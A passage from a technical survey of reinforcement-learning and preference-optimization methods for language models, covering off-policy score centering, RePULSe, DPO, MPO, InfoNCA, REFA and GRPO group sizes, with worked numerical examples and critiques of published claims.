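is the ordinary sample covariance from statistics, which is unbiased for any group size of two or more. The deviations $R_i-\bar R$ sum to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every $s_i$ would change nothing. With one ratio per response, the group mean therefore removes the entire effect of a constant shift in the rewards. It does not undo the cap itself, since 0.20 is still less than the true gradient of 0.25.

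When each token has its own ratio, the average of the sampled token's weighted gradient at each position depends on the text so far. These averages add up to a different total for each response, so they do not cancel even though the reward deviations sum to zero. This leaves a bias equal to the covariance between the reward and that total.

The policy in the earlier example picks plan A or plan B with equal probability, and the plans succeed 90% and 10% of the time. Suppose it then picks between two wordings, X and Y, that have no effect on the result. The training software gives each wording a probability of 50%, but the generation software samples X 60% of the time. Without ratios to correct for this mismatch, the average gradient for X's logit is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Even in a large group, the advantage averages +0.4 after plan A and −0.4 after plan B, so training pushes X's logit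 up by 0.04 after plan A and down by 0.04 after plan B. Capping the ratios at 1 halves this error, and only uncapped ratios remove it.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, remove the error by subtracting the average log-probability gradient, or "score". In the example, subtracting 0.1 from the gradient of the sampled wording leaves +0.4 for X and −0.6 for Y, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. A critic that predicted the exact expected reward after each plan would also remove the error on average, but score centering does not need a critic.

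The average is a sum over the vocabulary, so the program can calculate it from the probabilities that the two pieces of software assign. Storing all of these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only those of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and use the training software's probabilities for the rest. In their tests, this worked as well as the full calculation and added less than 1% to the running time.

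They call the error drift and argue that it is the main reason small mismatches destabilise training. Each update pulls the policy toward the sampler wherever the expected advantage is positive. The system then copies the updated policy back to the sampler, which reintroduces the same distortion, so the error accumulates. A fixed source of data does not cause this loop, because the policy can converge to it.

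Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with automatically checked answers, and found that the best baseline depended on the source of the responses. They slightly perturbed the sampler's parameters and compared three baseline choices. When the sampler never changed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, so that no response had a negative advantage. When the sampler received the updated policy after every step, using no baseline was the least stable choice and using the group mean was the most stable. Evidence for low baselines from fixed datasets may therefore not carry over to systems that keep generating responses.

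The larger tests trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics, with a sampler that stored its numbers at reduced precision. All methods used the group mean. The table gives accuracy on the training problems.

| Precision of the sampler | No correction | Capped token ratios | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | – | – |
| 8-bit, with a 4-bit cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
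| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | Under 5% | 12% | 30% |

Score centering clearly helps under the harshest conditions, but the mildest setting needed no correction. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe and used short responses, on the theory that mild mismatches cause the same damage over longer runs. Score centering also leaves one error in place, because it measures the covariance under the sampler's probabilities. Combining it with capped or masked ratios worked best in a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose sampler received a new policy only every 64 steps. Han and Hu likewise recommend score centering whenever a program limits token-level ratios, and consider it unnecessary with whole-response ratios and a group mean.

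A related problem arises when a system has no record of the sampler's probabilities and so cannot compute ratios. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that advantages which sum to zero may then fail to balance in the loss, because the current policy may assign very different log-probabilities to the positive and negative responses.

### Sampling bad responses on purpose

Off-policy sampling can also be deliberate. As training makes harmful responses rare, the policy has few chances to unlearn them. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second language model to find such responses. Its target distribution is proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$, where $r$ is a reward model's score, so it favours low-scoring responses that the policy might still produce. Their method, RePULSe, combines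 ordinary RLOO on the policy's own responses with an extra term that makes the low-scoring responses less likely.

Their first version of the extra term used REINFORCE with the mean reward of the bad samples as the baseline, and the policy soon learned to produce bad responses. The table shows why, using an example with four bad samples and a policy whose own responses have an average reward of 2.

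| Reward | Advantage, mean of the bad samples (−6.5) | Advantage, policy's own mean (2) |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −1.5 | −10 |
| −7 | −0.5 | −9 |
| −6 | +0.5 | −8 |
| −5 | +1.5 | −7 |

A group mean works as a baseline because the group normally represents the policy's usual responses. Here the group contains only the policy's worst responses, so a response can score above the mean and still be bad, and the update reinforces two of the four. Full importance ratios would correct this, but they would also shrink each bad response's weight in line with its tiny probability, which would defeat the purpose of searching for it.

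A higher baseline solves the problem. If $m$ is the mean reward of the bad samples and $b$ a higher baseline, then

$$R-b=(R-m)-(b-m),$$

so the higher baseline adds an equal push of $b-m$ against every sample, 8.5 in this example. Zhao and colleagues found in preliminary tests that using the policy's own mean reward worked about as well as dropping the rewards and pushing down all the bad samples equally. They chose the equal push because it is simpler. The probability taken from the bad samples goes to responses outside the group, which would be dangerous with an ordinary old dataset but is the aim here, since most of those responses are better. The second model also keeps adapting to the current policy, so training does not go on punishing responses that have already disappeared.

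In the main experiments, the researchers trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct against reward models on 20,000 prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful answers. They counted a response as bad if its score fell below a threshold they had chosen by reading examples. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad responses than PPO or RLOO, even though it made half as many policy updates to keep the total number of samples equal. It also appeared to resist automated attacks better, though that test covered only ten prompts.

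These models are small, their replies are at most 100 tokens long, and a strong KL penalty kept them close to their starting point. With a weaker penalty, training took longer to converge, and the ordinary methods were well ahead when they used their full number of updates.

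## Splitting responses into accepted and rejected sets: Multi-Preference Optimization

Some methods learn from fixed, already scored responses without computing advantages. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) compares two responses to a prompt, while Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) compares two sets of responses, split by the prompt's mean score. The mean determines only whether training pushes a response's probability up or down, and the loss determines how strongly.

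### One pair at a time: DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. The best policy for a reward $R$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z,$$

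where $Z$ is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of human comparisons, assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z$ cancels. Write $s$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and σ(z) for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss for a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$ is

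$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta s_w-\beta s_l\big),$$

and each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta s_l-\beta s_w\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big).$$

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. The factor σ is 0.5 when the policy still equals the reference policy. It falls to 0.12 when $\beta s_w$ exceeds $\beta s_l$ by 2, and to 0.02 when the gap is 4, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

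Many datasets contain more than two scored responses per prompt, but developers often keep only the best and the worst. If four responses score 9, 7, 4 and 2, the ones that score 7 and 4 have no effect on training. The size of the gap is also lost, because DPO treats a pair scored 9 and 8 the same as a pair scored 9 and 2.

Training on all six pairs doesn't necessarily work better than training on one. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the UltraFeedback dataset. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, which GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. People preferred the model trained on all six pairs to one trained on a single pair per prompt in only 48.1% of comparisons. Pairing the best response with each of the other three raised this to 58.1%. One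 possible reason is that once the policy ranks the 9 and the 7 well above the 4 and the 2, the two remaining pairs (9 over 7 and 4 over 2) push the 7 down and the 4 up.

### From a pair to two sets

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, put responses that score above the prompt's mean in an accepted set and the rest in a rejected set. Each response has a weight $u_i=e^{\beta s_i}$, and the loss is

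$$L=-\log P,\qquad P=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{accepted}}u_i}{\sum_{j}u_j},$$

where $P$ is the accepted set's share of the total weight. With one response in each set, this is the DPO loss. The weighted version multiplies each $u_i$ by $e^{\alpha|R_i-\bar R|}$, so responses far from the mean score $\bar R$ count for more.

Let $q_i$ be response $i$'s own share of the total weight. Differentiating the loss gives the push on its log-probability:

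$$+\beta\,q_i\,\frac{1-P}{P}\ \text{(accepted)},\qquad -\beta\,q_i\ \text{(rejected)}.$$

These pushes sum to zero over the prompt's responses, as advantages do with a group-mean baseline. Scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2 have a mean of 5.5. If all log-ratios start equal, each response has a quarter of the weight and $P$ is one half. The table gives the pushes in units of β, with α = 0.5 for the weighted loss. The last column divides the group-mean advantages by 10 to make the totals comparable.

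| Score | DPO, best and worst | MPO | Weighted MPO | Group-mean advantage, divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.37 | +0.35 |
| 7 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.35 |

Plain MPO uses all four responses but treats the responses scored 9 and 7 alike. With this α, the weighted version initially weights the responses in almost the same proportions as the group-mean advantage does.

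An appendix to the paper defines the extra term with the signed difference $R_i-\bar R$ instead of the distance. The pushes in the example would then be +0.055, +0.020, −0.055 and −0.020. Training would discourage the response scoring 4 almost three times as strongly as the one scoring 2, so the version with the distance makes more sense.

In the published code, the distance hardly changes the weights at the recommended settings. The code divides the scores by 10 and later multiplies the distance by β, which is 0.01, so a distance of 3.5 raises a response's weight by only 0.35%. If the experiments used this code and these settings, the weighted and plain versions were nearly the same method.

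### Pushes that depend on the policy

Unlike a group-mean advantage, which depends only on the rewards, MPO's push also depends on how far the response's probability has moved from the reference policy. Suppose that after some training the responses scoring 9, 7, 4 and 2 have weights of 2, 4, 1 and 0.5. The accepted set then has 80% of the total weight, and the pushes are +0.07, +0.13, −0.13 and −0.07. The response scoring 7 now gets twice the push of the one scoring 9 because its probability has risen more. The loss tends to increase any lead one accepted response has over another, regardless of their scores. Among rejected responses, it pushes down hardest on those that have lost the least probability.

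All pushes shrink as the accepted set's share, P, approaches one. The upward pushes add up to β(1−P), which is 0.5β at the start, 0.2β when P is 80% and 0.01β when it is 99%. This shrinking is useful on fixed data, where an ordinary negative advantage would keep pushing a response down however unlikely it had become. But the pushes never reach zero, and Gupta and colleagues show that the loss approaches its minimum only as the probability of every rejected response approaches zero, including responses just below the mean.

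β determines how soon the pushes begin to fade. With β = 0.01, the log-ratios of the accepted responses would have to exceed those of the rejected responses by about 220 for the accepted set to reach a share of 90%, so the pushes may have faded little in the reported experiments.

### A target for every response: InfoNCA

InfoNCA, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses no accepted and rejected sets. It gives each response a target share of the total weight,

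$$p_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\alpha}},$$

and pushes the response's log-probability by $\beta(p_i-q_i)$. A response rises while its share is below the target and falls if it overshoots. With α = 5, the targets for scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2 are 44%, 29%, 16% and 11%. Starting from equal shares of 25%, the 9 and the 7 rise. With α = 1, the target for the 7 is only 12%, so it falls although it is above the mean. The score that separates rising from falling responses at the start is 6.2 in the first case and 7.7 in the second, and it approaches the mean as α grows. With two responses and α close to zero, InfoNCA becomes DPO.

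Gupta and colleagues call InfoNCA's solution suboptimal because it leaves some weight on bad responses. Under ideal conditions, however, that solution is the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. InfoNCA's finite target also seems safer when scores are noisy. If the mean score is 5.5, MPO keeps lowering the probability of a response that scored 5.4, even though a second rating might have put it above the mean.

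In experiments by Chen and colleagues, people preferred InfoNCA's answers to DPO's in 56.9% of comparisons. Using four responses per prompt instead of two raised the average score of InfoNCA and a related method on two chat benchmarks from 81.9 to 83.5.

### MPO's experiments

Gupta and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to follow instructions, then trained them on UltraFeedback's existing responses and GPT-4 ratings. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, both in percent. Language models judged the responses in both tests.

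| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| DPO, all pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| MPO, best response against the rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
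| Weighted MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

MPO beat DPO by 1.8 and 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and roughly tied with it on Arena-Hard. The paper reports standard errors only for a later set of AlpacaEval runs, where they are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so these leads may be noise. Accepting every response above the mean scored higher than accepting only the best response, on both tests and with both models. Both methods use the same loss and all four responses, and differ only in where they split the responses.

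Gupta and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned versions of both models on their own responses. Each model generated five responses per prompt, and the Skywork reward model scored them. The two highest-scoring responses formed the accepted set and the two lowest formed the rejected set, so these runs did not split responses at the mean. On AlpacaEval 2, MPO scored 28.2% with Mistral, against 26.8% for DPO, and 49.0% with Llama, against 40.3%. On Arena-Hard, it scored 22.7% with Mistral, against 16.3% for DPO, and 46.2% with Llama, against 32.6%. The DPO scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in training data may explain part of these gaps. In tests with Llama, scores rose as the number of responses per prompt grew from two to eight.

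The paper's abstract claims an improvement of "up to" about 17.5% over the best earlier method on AlpacaEval 2. No pair of published scores gives exactly that figure. The closest pair comes from a third setting, which uses three rounds of sampling and training. Mistral scored 33.42% there with MPO and 28.53% with Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier method, which is a relative gain of 17.1% (4.9 points). The gain with Llama in the same round was larger, from 38.78% to 53.75%.

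The main tables also leave out SimPO, a strong pairwise method, although they include other scores from the SimPO paper. A later paper by the same lead authors lists SimPO at 21.5% with Mistral and 22.0% with Llama in the UltraFeedback setting, higher than weighted MPO with both models.

### Does more data remove bias?

Gupta and colleagues also claim to prove that "alignment bias" falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses per prompt. They define this bias as the difference between the trained model's average value of some attribute, such as length, and the average over all acceptable responses. The proof assumes that the trained model's average equals the average of the accepted samples, so it establishes only the familiar fact that larger samples give more accurate averages. It does not show that minimising the MPO loss makes the model match the samples'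 average, and the loss gives no reason to expect this, since it keeps pushing accepted responses up relative to rejected ones.

Even for a sample average, the bound is much too high. The definition averages over all prompts, so random errors on different prompts largely cancel. If an attribute has standard deviation σ, one acceptable response to each of 64,000 prompts gives an error of about σ/253, whereas the bound for one response is σ. Systematic errors are more serious. If the scorer favours long responses, the accepted responses will be too long on average, however many there are.

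The introduction also incorrectly states that GRPO works only with verifiable rewards. The report that introduced GRPO used neural reward models, and later work used it for chat with a reward model trained on human preferences. The MPO paper itself runs GRPO on GPT-4's ratings. GRPO's low scores there are weak evidence against it, because it normally trains on fresh responses from the current policy, but here it trained on fixed responses from other models.

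### REFA: no reference model

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, keep the split at the mean but drop the reference policy, so training needs only one model in memory. A response's weight becomes $e^{\beta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token, and the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{\sum_{\text{accepted}}e^{\beta\ell_i}}{\sum_{\text{accepted}}e^{\beta\ell_i}+\gamma\sum_{\text{rejected}}e^{\beta\ell_j}},$$

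where γ sets the strength of the penalty on rejected responses. Without a reference policy, the weights are unequal from the start. With β = 1, an accepted response that averages −0.5 per token gets 2.7 times the push of one that averages −1.5, even if they have the same score. The loss thus favours accepted responses that the policy already finds likely.

Averaging over tokens also lets the policy lower the average log-probability of a rejected response by ending it early, without learning what was wrong with it, because longer coherent texts tend to have a higher average log-probability per token. REFA therefore adds a penalty on the probability of stopping. The penalty grows with the gap in length between the response and the longest response to the same prompt.

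In the UltraFeedback setting, REFA scored 22.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral and 25.6% with Llama, compared with 21.5% and 22.0% for SimPO, which also has no reference model. A version of REFA weighted by the signed difference from the mean scored 24.6% and 26.6%. In the example above, this weighting made the push on the worst response smaller than the push on the second worst. REFA's advantage over MPO is less consistent when models train on their own responses. After three rounds, REFA scored higher than MPO with Mistral (34.9% to 33.4%) but lower with Llama (52.2% to 53.8%).

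### Groups of two

With two responses, the factor (G−1)/G is one half, so the group-mean advantages are $\tfrac12(R_1-R_2)$ and $-\tfrac12(R_1-R_2)$, half the RLOO advantages. As in RLOO, the update is a multiple of $\nabla\log\pi(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2)$, the same kind of difference that DPO uses. The multiplier depends on the reward gap, whereas in DPO it depends on how well the policy already separates the pair.

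Objectives over larger groups can also be written in terms of pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO with 0/1 rewards as a contrast over all pairs of a correct and a wrong response. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, GRPO and DPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting" of such pairs. MPO also weights pairs, giving each pair of an accepted and a rejected response a weight of $\beta q_iq_j/P$. The equivalence is loose because changing the relative weights of the pairs can change the direction of their sum, and because DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset whereas GRPO keeps sampling.

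Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, concluded from the link to DPO that GRPO does not need large groups. They trained three models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a checker, using groups of either two or 16 responses. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

The 98.1% includes accuracy the models already had before training. Averaged over the five pairs of runs and five benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of 16. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement with an eighth of the responses. In a longer run on MATH, groups of two also reached higher accuracy than groups of 16, and in less time, when the program replaced pairs whose two responses had equal rewards.

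Wu and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the gradients of correct and wrong responses, which would let subtraction cancel shared noise. But the responses to a given prompt are sampled independently from the policy, so their gradients have zero covariance for that prompt, and subtracting one from the other adds variance. A simpler explanation is that a batch of fixed size can cover eight times as many prompts with groups of two as with groups of 16.

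Changing the group size also changes which prompts get the most weight. With two responses and 0/1 rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns advantages of ±0.5 into ±1, the same values RLOO gives. GRPO with groups of two therefore optimizes the plain success rate, without the extra weight that larger groups give to very hard and very easy prompts.

Hard prompts are the main weakness of small groups. At a success rate of 1%, a group of two includes a correct response 2% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that eight successive pairs find a correct answer at least as often as one group of 16, as long as the policy does not get worse. But their main runs used only an eighth as many responses with groups of two as with groups of 16, so the proof does not apply to those runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends groups of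 two mainly for success rates between 30% and 70%.

Other results suggest that the best group size depends on the budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 responses on 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with groups of 32 learned the most from a given number of problems, but smaller groups were better when compute was scarce. A formula from Bay and Yearick implies that GRPO needs about 10 responses to come within 5% of its large-group update when the success rate is 50%, and about 28 when it is 10%.

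Wu and colleagues tested only 0/1 rewards and left graded rewards to future work. With a reward model, one response in nearly every pair would score higher than the other, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the pair's rewards, the advantages would be ±1 whether the gap was large or negligible. The closest evidence from human preferences is the 2024 comparison of RLOO with PPO, in which increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to four barely changed RLOO's average win rate.

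### The best of four bad responses

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 3, 2, 1 and 0 out of 10. MPO accepts the responses that scored 3 and 2 and pushes up their probability exactly as it would for responses that scored 9 and 8 in a group with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6. DPO, InfoNCA and the group-mean advantage also treat the two groups identically, because they depend only on differences between scores.

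In theory this is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change the best policy under a KL penalty. If the policy's responses usually score 1.5, making a response that scores 3 more likely is progress. In on-policy training, better responses can then appear and raise the mean above 3, at which point training starts to make such a response less likely.

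A fixed dataset has no such correction. The response that scored 3 stays in the accepted set throughout training, even if it is harmful or false and a refusal would have been better. A fixed baseline of 5 would make all four responses less likely, but the probability they lose could go to text that nobody has scored. It may be safer to skip prompts without an acceptable response, or to add a good response from another source. Both options require scores with an absolute meaning, such as ratings against a rubric, which a reward model trained only on comparisons within each prompt does not provide.

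Relative losses can also make the best response less likely. DPO's loss falls as long as the preferred response gains on the rejected one, even if both lose probability. Chen and colleagues saw this decline with DPO and InfoNCA and proposed NCA, a variant that trains each response's log-ratio toward its own target. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 24.5% to 35.7% with NCA and to 25.5% with DPO. For the larger Mixtral-8×7B, NCA raised the average from 56.3% to 57.9%, while DPO lowered it to 50.1%.

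Chen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the preferred response's likelihood does more damage in mathematics and coding, where that response is often the correct answer and not just the better of two attempts. NCA keeps the preferred response likely whether or not it is good. It calculates its targets from the scores within the group, so it too would reinforce the best of four bad responses.
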